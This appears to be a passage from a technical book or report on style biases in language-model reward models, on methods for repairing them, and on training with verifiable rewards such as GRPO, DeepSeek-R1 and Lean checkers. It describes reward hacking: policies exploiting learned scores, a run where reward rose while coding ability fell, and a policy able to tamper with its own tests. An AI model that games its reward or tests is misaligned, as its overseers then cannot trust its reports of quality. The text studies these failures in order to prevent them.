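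The running example shows how easily such pairs can over-correct. The reward model's only input is whether an answer contains a list, and the answer with the list wins 65.5% of the time in 100 ordinary pairs. Adding 31 pairs in which the list always loses lowers the overall win rate to 50% and the bonus for lists to zero. Adding 100 such pairs instead lowers the win rate to 33% and turns the bonus of 0.64 into a penalty of 0.72. A real reward model could also lower its loss on the new pairs by detecting that the chosen answer is better, so more pairs would be needed to have this effect. The right number would still depend on how strong the bias was initially.

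Ties avoid this problem. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in style, with a label that favours neither. In the example, 100 ties would halve the bonus to 0.31, and no number of ties could turn it into a penalty. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Moya, Semendinger and others that, in a simplified model, ties reduce reliance on irrelevant features without harming what the model learns about relevant ones. Constructing ties automatically is still an open problem.

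According to Wang and colleagues, developers in practice mostly collect more data and select it carefully. The Skywork-V2 models' results on RM-Bench show how well this can work. However, it took tens of millions of preference pairs, and models from the same family had over-corrected for length in the tests on GSM8K.

### Separate scores for content and style

A change to the training loss can keep all the data. Zhang and colleagues adapted a design that Chen and others had introduced for length in 2024, in which the reward model gives each answer two scores, one for content and one for style. Training lowers this loss:

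loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + λ · (|corr(content score, count)| − corr(style score, count))

Here, s is the sum of the two scores, "count" is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and "corr" is the correlation across a batch of answers. The researchers apply the bracketed part once to the preferred answers in the batch and once to the rejected ones. The constant λ sets the strength of the bracketed part.

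The sum of the scores still has to predict people's choices, including any preference for bold text. The correlation terms move that preference out of the content score and into the style score. After training, the developer discards the style score and uses the content score as the reward. Zhang and colleagues write that they evaluated the style score, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because a score trained to follow the number of bold words could hardly have produced win rates close to 50%.

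Bold text appeared in fewer than 2% of the answers, so many batches contained none and the correlations were unstable. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained bold text and skipped the correlation terms when a batch had none. The table shows win rates on matched pairs, then accuracy on the filtered version of RewardBench.

| Repair | Bold | Lists | Reasoning | Safety | Chat | Hard chat |
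|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 89.0% | 92.5% | 85.1% | 83.1% | 98.3% | 71.4% |
| Delete formatted answers | 49.0% | 52.5% | 81.4% | 75.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% |
| Two scores for bold, no grouping (λ = 0.1) | 56.0% | – | 81.0% | 75.8% | 84.2% | 63.3% |
| Two scores for bold, grouped (λ = 0.1) | 54.5% | – | 88.6% | 83.3% | 98.0% | 72.5% |
| Two scores for bold and lists, grouped (λ = 0.2) | 50.5% | 53.0% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 97.2% | 72.8% |

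Without grouping, the two-score model lost about as much accuracy as the one trained on less data, and much more in chat. With grouping, it lost almost none, and its accuracy in reasoning rose.

Removing the correlation between a style feature and the reward can create a bias against that feature. Suppose answers with lists have content worth 0.3 points more on average, because careful writers use more lists. The scores of a model that scored content perfectly would then correlate with lists, and the loss would penalise the correlation. To remove it, the model would have to score answers with lists 0.3 points below what their content is worth, and it would then favour the plain version in matched pairs. The win rates in the table show no sign of this. The risk is greater with length, which is harder to separate from content.

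Zhang and colleagues used the repaired model to re-rank eight existing chatbots. Most of the Llama-based models fell in the ranking, and the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic rose. This suggests that formatting had influenced the original ranking, but it doesn't show how training on the repaired scores would change a policy.

### Reweighting the preference pairs

The method in *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, keeps every preference pair but changes how much each one counts. To work out which pairs are responsible for the bias, the researchers started with their baseline from the RM-Bench comparison, a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They made 400 slightly altered versions of it by adding random noise to its parameters, while keeping the parameters close to their trained values and the training loss low. For each version, they measured the loss on the training pairs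 and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons.

Some training pairs have a low loss in the same versions that do well on the hard comparisons. Giving those pairs more weight should improve the model's performance in the hard condition. The measure of this relationship is called a susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the benchmark, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative value means that extra weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. Wang and colleagues then calculated the smallest changes in the weights that would, to a first approximation, raise the loss on the easy comparisons and lower it on the normal and hard ones. The easy loss has to rise somewhat because an unbiased model gets no help from style on those comparisons. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. Finally,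 they trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

The table gives average accuracy over five training runs. For the last row, the researchers set separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

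By the same rough calculation as for the RM-Bench leaders, a more elaborate style raised a response's score by about 0.67 standard deviations before the three-target repair and 0.23 after it. Correctness raised it by about 0.5 both times. The repair therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the credit for style but did not make the model better at recognising correct answers. Hard accuracy more than doubled in general chat, from 29.9% to 65.9%, but stayed at about 29% for code.

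The three-target repair sharply reduced accuracy on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is to answer, and the wrong one is to refuse. In the easy condition, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the data as a whole, and more than a quarter had their labels reversed. They contain useful evidence against needless refusals but also reward length, so the repair suppressed both. When the researchers restored their weights to 1, the fall in accuracy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 percentage points and the overall gain in the hard condition remained.

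Setting fifteen targets also avoided the collapse, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score more. The targets for the repair and the main test of its success both came from RM-Bench, so the model may have improved more on this benchmark than it would elsewhere. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their settings.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Other models can reuse the resulting weights, but mainly within the same family. The three-target weights raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

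### Adjusting a finished reward model

Other repairs require no retraining. A reward model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from the final ones. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in these activations that corresponds to wordiness. They ran concise and wordy correct solutions to the same mathematics problems through the model, averaged the activations for each kind and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result to unit length, which gives a direction p, and corrected the activations h of any new answer like this:

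h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the activations point in the wordy direction, and α = 1 removes that component completely.

In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, so the correction subtracts a fixed multiple of p · h from the score. The multiple is positive if the model favours wordiness and negative if the model penalises it, so the same procedure can correct either bias. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the correction reduced both the older DeBERTa model's preference for wordy solutions and the newer models' penalty for them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

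The researchers also used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers. The correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt was already weak, and it fell to 0.04 on general requests and 0.007 on GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing a direction completely can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and tested whether a reward model preferred high confidence more often on questions it could answer correctly. In the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing them at half strength left it almost unchanged. The Llama-based model's preference for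 confident wording seems to have partly reflected whether it could identify the right answer.

The method did not work well for the bias towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues could not lower the reward models' scores for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestions without causing other problems, such as lower scores for agreeing with right ones. They conclude that some biases are too entangled with useful signals for a single direction to separate them.

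SteerRM, a 2026 method by Sun and others, finds features associated with Markdown in a reward model's activations and suppresses them whenever the model scores an answer. According to Wang and colleagues, its best result in the main comparison was a gain of 10.3 percentage points in RM-Bench's hard condition, with a loss of 5.5 points in the easy one. When Sun and others identified the features from RM-Bench's own examples, the gain in the hard condition reached 13.2 points on another model. This is close to the result from reweighting, and SteerRM requires no training.

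A developer can correct the scores without looking inside the model. Huang and others (2025) fit a smooth curve to the relationship between reward and answer length, then subtract from each score the curve's value at that answer's length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on five reward models with prompts from AlpacaEval. With all the prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original.

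Subtracting a length trend fitted across prompts can wrongly penalise long answers, because different prompts need answers of different lengths. Suppose essays average 820 words and score 5, while answers to questions about dates average 20 words and score 2. A straight line through these averages rises by 0.375 points per 100 words. Subtracting it would penalise the longer of two equally good essays at that rate, even if the reward model had no length bias when comparing essays. A policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the correlation between length and score within prompts is the one that matters for training.

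Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models. This can reduce errors that differ between the models, but Fein and colleagues note that ensembles can't isolate and remove a particular feature. If all the models learned from the same data to favour lists, their average will too.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Even a repair that removes its target may leave the policy worse off. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias makes the policy exploit another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using a Skywork-V2 reward model and a penalty on length:

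reward = score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

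The third measure is the chance that the policy states more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence was uninformative. In TriviaQA, the policy answers factual questions in its own words. Neither accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, nor the policy's tendency to give in to users changed to a statistically clear degree. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting policy's levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

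The penalty may have raised confidence by encouraging policies to drop phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". Before the penalty, a policy might have kept these phrases as part of a longer, more careful answer. Dropping them now saves tokens and may also raise the score, because reward models often scored such phrases down in the matched-pair tests.

It is less clear that misplaced confidence explains the 15-point fall in accuracy. Pressure to be brief may also have lowered accuracy directly, by making the policy leave out reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. The penalty was also very strong. With the λ = 8 and KL coefficient of 0.02 that Lamparth and colleagues used, each extra token would divide an answer's odds by e⁴, or about 55, if training reached the optimum. A milder correction might do much less harm. In the earlier GRPO experiments on length inflation, Li and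 colleagues scaled down the reward for unusually long answers, and scores on chat benchmarks improved, but those benchmarks might not have revealed overconfidence.

Length is also linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Penalising length could therefore encourage flattery, although it did not clearly do so in their training experiment.

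### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the damage

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias or over-corrects it, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. This is because a repair's effect depends on which features occur together in the starting policy's answers, and the same test set can be used with many different policies.

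A version of the earlier length example shows how this works. When features follow a joint normal distribution, a bonus for one feature also shifts the average of every feature correlated with it:

change in another feature = bonus × covariance with the rewarded feature / β

Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0.002 per word and β is 0.1. The standard deviations across answers are 50 words for length, 0.2 for accuracy and 0.1 for stated confidence. The user cares only about accuracy. A developer removes the length bonus. The table shows the results for four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with accuracy and confidence.

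| Correlation of length with accuracy | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.06 | 0 | Successful repair |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.06 | +0.04 | Improvement with a side effect |
| +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.06 | +0.04 | Bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | Over-correction |

All four cases use the same reward model, repair and test set, so every test-set score is the same and cannot be used to distinguish the cases. This applies to RewardBench accuracy, RM-Bench accuracy and win rates on matched pairs.

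The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Tests on fixed answers may still predict a policy's performance fairly well on average, and the comparison of RM-Bench scores with trained policies gave weak evidence that they do. But the predictions can fail badly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and others in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

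Repairs can also change the spread of the scores, which ranking tests don't measure. In Fein and colleagues' experiments, removing a direction generally narrowed the gap between the average scores of chosen and rejected answers. A narrower spread acts like a larger β, so training changes the policy less in every respect. After such a repair, the policy might use less bold text only because it learned less from the reward model overall.

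### Testing repairs on a policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. In five cases, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of these results came from the review's own tests, and one concerned the method of Fein and colleagues, which Lamparth helped develop. That method still improved results for four of the five reward models. Another 12 papers reported that a policy improved, but not what happened to its other style features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. The review therefore found few demonstrated failures, and many of the repairs may work well.

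To test a repair, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the original and repaired reward models to guide the same starting policy, with either best-of-n sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning. Researchers should compare the resulting answers for correctness and for at least length, confidence and flattery. They should repeat the test with a starting policy from a different model family, since the outcome can depend on the family, and report any change in the spread of the scores.

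Lamparth and colleagues prove that such measurements are enough to distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from their definitions, which classify a repair by its effect on the policy's true reward and irrelevant features. The proof assumes that researchers can measure the true reward and have a complete list of those features. The list will be incomplete, and a check on length, confidence and flattery would have missed ChatGPT's goblins. The true reward is easiest to measure on questions with known answers, such as those in TriviaQA. For advice or essays, researchers would need people or a model judge to compare the answers, and those judgments may contain the same style biases.

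## Training on checked answers in mathematics and code

When a program can check whether an answer is correct, developers can replace the learned score with a verifiable reward instead of trying to remove style from the score. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report by Lambert and others on a family of open models, gave this method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method keeps the rest of the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty. Other researchers had already trained models on checked mathematics answers. The Tulu team extended the idea to other tasks and made it one stage in training a general chatbot.

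### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checker compares final answers. The policy is prompted to write its final answer in a fixed place, usually a box. The checker extracts the answer, removes irrelevant formatting such as extra spaces, and compares the result with a reference answer. For algebra, it can subtract one expression from the other and simplify the result. If the reference is (x + 1)² and the policy wrote x² + 2x + 1, the difference simplifies to zero, so the answers match.

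The decorated February answer, which ends in 29, gets a reward of 0. If the policy corrects the number to 28, it gets 1, with or without the emojis around the box, because the style of the surrounding text doesn't affect the reward. The form of the boxed answer still can. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of checker simple but brittle, because a policy can solve a problem and then write the answer in a form that the checker doesn't recognise.

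For code, the checker copies the program out of the answer, runs it on a set of inputs in an isolated environment and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It gives the reward only if every output is right and the program finishes in time. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the number of days in February of a given year. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but fails on 1900. If the tests included no year like 1900, the faulty program would get the reward.

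The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built tests for programming problems while developing its reasoning model R1. The team collected 7,655 problems from two contest sites that don't publish their tests. One of DeepSeek's language models wrote programs to generate test inputs. The team used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that caught mistakes in known incorrect solutions.

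DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. A proof written for people skips steps, and there is no reference answer to compare it with. Proof checkers such as Lean avoid this problem by requiring the proof in a formal language. Somebody first has to translate the theorem into that language. For example, this line states and proves that 400 does not divide 1900:

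`example : 1900 % 400 ≠ 0 := by decide`

The part before `:=` is the claim that dividing 1900 by 400 leaves a nonzero remainder. The part after it is the proof, which here is just an instruction to do the calculation. Lean expands such instructions into a complete proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Before giving the reward, the checker must also confirm that the policy proved the theorem it was given, added no assumptions and left no part of the proof marked as unfinished.

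Lean doesn't need a reference proof, so it can check work on problems that nobody has solved. AI systems have solved some famous open problems in mathematics, and Lean has confirmed some of their proofs. Comments that praise a proof don't affect whether Lean accepts it, just as comments in a program don't affect its tests.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most recent work on verifiable rewards uses GRPO or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO, which needs an extra model to estimate the policy's average score on a prompt. GRPO has the policy write a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average instead. Each answer then gets an advantage:

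advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes the words in the two correct answers more likely and the words in the other six less likely. Rarer successes get more weight, so if only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. If all eight were correct or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a training method that filters out such groups.

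When a checker assigns the rewards, adding an emoji to an answer changes neither its reward nor its advantage. With a learned reward model, it can change both. Suppose eight answers are equally good, two of them contain emojis, and the reward model adds 0.01 for an emoji but otherwise scores all eight the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the size of the bonus. The two answers with emojis therefore get advantages of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if a checker had marked only those two correct. A checker would actually give all eight the same reward, so there would be no update. Real scores also vary for other reasons, which would usually dilute the effect, but even a tiny style bias can matter in GRPO when the answers hardly differ in quality.

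A verifiable reward can still reinforce a stylistic tic. Training raises the probability of everything in a correct answer, including its emojis. If both correct answers in the original group have an emoji and so do two of the wrong ones, the advantages of the answers with emojis sum to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.3, so the update favours emojis. In another group, emojis may appear mostly in wrong answers, and the update then disfavours them. If emojis are equally common in correct and wrong answers, these updates cancel out on average. They accumulate only if the policy's correct answers to a question tend to have more emojis than its wrong ones. Using more emojis on easy questions wouldn't be enough, because GRPO compares answers to the same question.

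When people choose the winning answers, emojis could be more common in those answers because people like them. If a checker is used instead, any link between emojis and winning must come from chance or a real association with correctness.

The original version of GRPO has a length bias that doesn't come from the reward. It averages over the tokens in each answer, so a wrong answer's −0.58 becomes −0.0058 per token in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less, which can let wrong answers grow longer. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, so every token has the same weight.

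### The running example with a checker

In the running example, the learned score gave 0.64 for a list and 0.20 for a correct answer. Suppose a checker replaces that score and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1, exponential tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and leaves the odds of a list unchanged.

| | Start | Learned score | Verifiable reward |
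|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a list | 10% | 98.5% | 10% |
| Correct answers | 1% | 7% | 99.6% |

The policy moves about 4.6 nats from its start, entirely towards correct answers. When the reward model couldn't tell convincing wrong answers from correct ones, the share of correct answers was limited to 4.8%. With checked answers, convincing wrong answers get a reward of 0 like any other wrong answer, so the share of correct answers still reaches 99.6%.

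Lists stay at 10% only because the example assumes they are equally common in correct and wrong answers. If 30% of the policy's correct answers had lists before training, the trained policy would use lists about 30% of the time. At this optimum, a style feature ends up about as common as it was among the correct answers before training. A reward model that has learned to favour lists can instead push their use towards 100%.

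The 99.6% figure is for the best possible policy under the penalty, which training may not reach. When 1% of answers are correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer only about 8% of the time, so most groups provide no training signal at first. If the policy were correct once in a million answers, it would almost never receive a reward.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used verifiable rewards on a model with 671 billion parameters. The first version, R1-Zero, started from a base model that had learned only to continue text, and went straight to reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team's preprint, describes two rewards with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was correct. The format reward encouraged the policy to put its reasoning between two tags, so that a program could separate it from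 the answer. The format reward is for presentation, but it follows a fixed rule that doesn't favour bold text or a confident tone.

DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It had found them susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so preferences about formatting could not have affected these scores. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. DeepSeek didn't publish a matching run with a learned reward, so the gains don't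 show how much the choice of reward contributed.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. Guo and colleagues report scores after each stage. The last two columns give scores on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4 models.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checked rewards | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
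| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then checked rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3, then checked and preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

From Dev1 to Dev2, reinforcement learning with checked rewards raised the AIME score by 15 points, while one chat score rose by about 6 points and the other fell by about 4. This stage also rewarded the model for keeping to one language. Training on correct answers evidently did little to make the model's writing more appealing to the judge. In the last stage, by contrast, the chat scores rose sharply, AlpacaEval by more than 25 points and Arena-Hard by almost 17, while AIME rose by less than 2.

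GPT-4 models tend to favour formatted text, and AlpacaEval adjusts only for length, so some of the final jump may reflect formatting and some may reflect better answers. On contest programming, R1's rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 in the same stage, a larger gain than the "marginal improvements" that Guo and colleagues describe in code and mathematics. Because the last stage combined both kinds of reward, the scores can't show which kind caused each change.

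DeepSeek took several precautions with its preference rewards. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, and kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. The reward model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

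*DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph of one such run, in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This is unusually direct evidence from a leading developer that a learned score can rise while a measurable ability gets worse. But DeepSeek doesn't describe how the answers changed, so the policy may have been exploiting something other than style.

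### Checked and learned rewards compared

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues that a program running tests "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". Several experiments have tested how much this affects the trained policy.

The Tulu team trained policies on GSM8K with six strengths of KL penalty. Some policies received only the checker's reward, while others also received a reward model's score. The checker's reward alone gave better results on GSM8K. Adding the reward model's score made the results noisier, especially on the average across all the team's benchmarks. A reward model was still useful for initialization, because PPO worked best when the model that estimates average reward started as a copy of one.

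The gains from checked rewards were modest. In the final 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, and the AlpacaEval score rose by one point. The starting policy had already been through DPO and was good at these problems, which left less room for improvement than R1-Zero had. Over-optimisation also occurred, since a mathematics checker doesn't penalise the loss of abilities it doesn't test. With weaker KL penalties, policies moved further from their starting point, and their average score across all the benchmarks usually fell.

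*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a more recent comparison, included a reward model without a checker. The researchers trained two policies on either 2,000 problems whose answers a program could easily check or 2,000 whose answers were in awkward forms. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy and training problems | Start | Reward model | Checker | Both |
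|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, easy to check | 48.2% | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, hard to check | 48.2% | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| OctoThinker 8B, easy to check | 33.3% | 38.1% | 37.6% | 40.1% |
| OctoThinker 8B, hard to check | 33.3% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.0% |

On problems that were easy to check, the checker did slightly better with one policy, and the reward model did better by an even smaller margin with the other. On problems that were hard to check, the reward model did better, by a wide margin for Qwen, because checkers often reject correct answers written in unfamiliar forms.

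These results don't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's warning about learned rewards, because the reward model here was a specialist in mathematics. Tao and colleagues note that developers train most such models on problems with checkable answers, so its scores probably reflected correctness more than people's taste. The training runs were also short, and over-optimisation takes time to appear. The comparison suggests that a learned score can work about as well as a checker when its labels reflect correctness and training doesn't optimise against it too heavily. It provides little evidence about reward models fitted to general human preferences.

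The combined method did best in all four rows. It uses the checker to divide answers into correct and incorrect, then uses the reward model to rank them within each group. In one setting, rewards run from −0.05 to 0.05 for wrong answers and from 0.95 to 1.05 for correct ones. Style therefore cannot raise an answer that the checker rejects above one that it accepts. But if the checker accepts every answer to a question, the reward model alone determines their order. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can then turn small differences in score into full-sized advantages, so any style bias in the reward model could affect training again.

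*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) points out that a checker can also contain a language model, for example to judge whether two expressions are equivalent. Such a checker handles more forms of answer but gives the policy a learned model to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) sampled answers throughout training and compared their rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts. After about 450 rounds, the rewards from a small model fine-tuned to verify answers had moved well away from those verdicts, while the rewards from fixed rules stayed close to them.

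*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar split when a model judge supplied the reward. Without an extra stabilising method, accuracy as scored by the judge diverged from accuracy as scored by fixed rules. In another experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a rule-based reward improved its accuracy on MATH from 46.3% to 54.8%. The researchers found that training with this reward could concentrate on the easiest questions, so even a reward for correctness doesn't guarantee equal progress on all kinds of problem.

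### Style without a reward

A checker neither rewards nor constrains style, so answers can become less readable, repeat a phrase or switch languages without losing any reward. The KL penalty discourages such changes, but R1-Zero's was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and the team replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The policy's style could therefore move far from where it began over 10,400 steps.

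Training changed how R1-Zero wrote. Its reasoning grew to thousands of tokens on some problems, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The reward didn't depend on these words, but they may accompany useful behaviour, because a policy that stops to check its work can catch errors. "Wait" was almost absent at first and surged after about step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at around the same time, at step 8,200, so some of the surge may reflect the extra room.

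In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in small models they had trained from scratch. The training data contained mathematics solutions in several recognisable formats, some in code and some in prose. The researchers then trained the models further with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The models quickly settled on one format and almost stopped using the others. In one case, a format that began at 28% of answers replaced one that began at 62%.

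In the running example, a feature could become only about as common as it was among correct answers, because the policy could learn correctness directly. A format can become more common than that if the policy can't improve its accuracy. A small model may find it easier to change format than to get better at mathematics. Suppose it solves 30% of problems when it writes code and 20% when it writes prose, and can't yet improve either rate. Writing code then earns 0.1 more reward on average, which has the same effect as a style bonus of 0.1. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of code by 2.7 with β = 0.1, and by about 22,000 with β = 0.01.

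Usually the winning format was the one that had been most accurate before training, as this account predicts. But with a different mixture of training data, one model settled on a less accurate format, and its overall accuracy fell. Smaller habits became uniform too. One model had used different kinds of quotation marks around the descriptions in its code, but after training it almost always used the same kind. That choice can't affect whether the program works, so it must have spread by chance or alongside something else in the correct answers. In one comparison, a stronger KL penalty preserved some variety of format, and final accuracy was similar.

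Language mixing is harder to explain. Guo and colleagues connect it with the base model's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. That explains why the model could mix the two languages, but not why reinforcement learning would encourage it. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examined successive versions of another model as it trained on checked answers. Mixing increased over time, and among answers to the same question, those that mixed languages were correct more often, so GRPO would have reinforced them.

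To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues prevented the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview from using English words when it answered Chinese prompts. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on 500 MATH problems but improved on a set of questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The restriction may also do harm of its own by blocking a technical term the model was about to use. Mixing probably helps on some problems, but part of it may be a habit that spread to problems where it doesn't help.

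DeepSeek's report about R1-Zero should also be read with some caution. Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero switched languages on only 10.9% of Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% for R1, which was supposed to mix languages less. They suspect the difference arose because they generated answers by always picking the most probable next word. DeepSeek provides clearer evidence from a controlled test, in which it trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. The model's language became steadily less consistent without this reward but stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, but coding scores were slightly lower.

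Developers who want a particular style therefore have to train for it separately. DeepSeek did this partly by fine-tuning R1 on examples in a conversational first-person style that users find engaging. As a result, R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

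A checker can supply the reward for style features that a program can measure. The Tulu team included prompts with explicit constraints on the answer and rewarded answers that met them. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points, for example, a program can count them. This method rewards a list only when the user wants one.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a verifiable reward with a learned reward for resembling human examples, which is meant to cover qualities that are harder to define. The learned reward comes from a second model that keeps learning during training to tell the policy's answers from the examples. In a programming task where the policy could tamper with its own tests, the combined reward greatly improved accuracy with little cheating. Training on the human examples without the verifiable reward also led to little cheating, but accuracy barely improved. The experiment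 measured cheating, so it only indirectly supports using this method to control style.

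## Where checked rewards fail, and what is done without a check

Rule-based checkers sometimes reject correct answers in an unfamiliar form, such as "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours".

To measure how often this happens, *From Accuracy to Robustness* collected 8,000 solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o label each one right or wrong. It then tested three widely used rule-based checkers on the solutions from one strong model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. The rejection rate was higher for stronger models, which solved problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, one checker rejected more than half of the correct answers.

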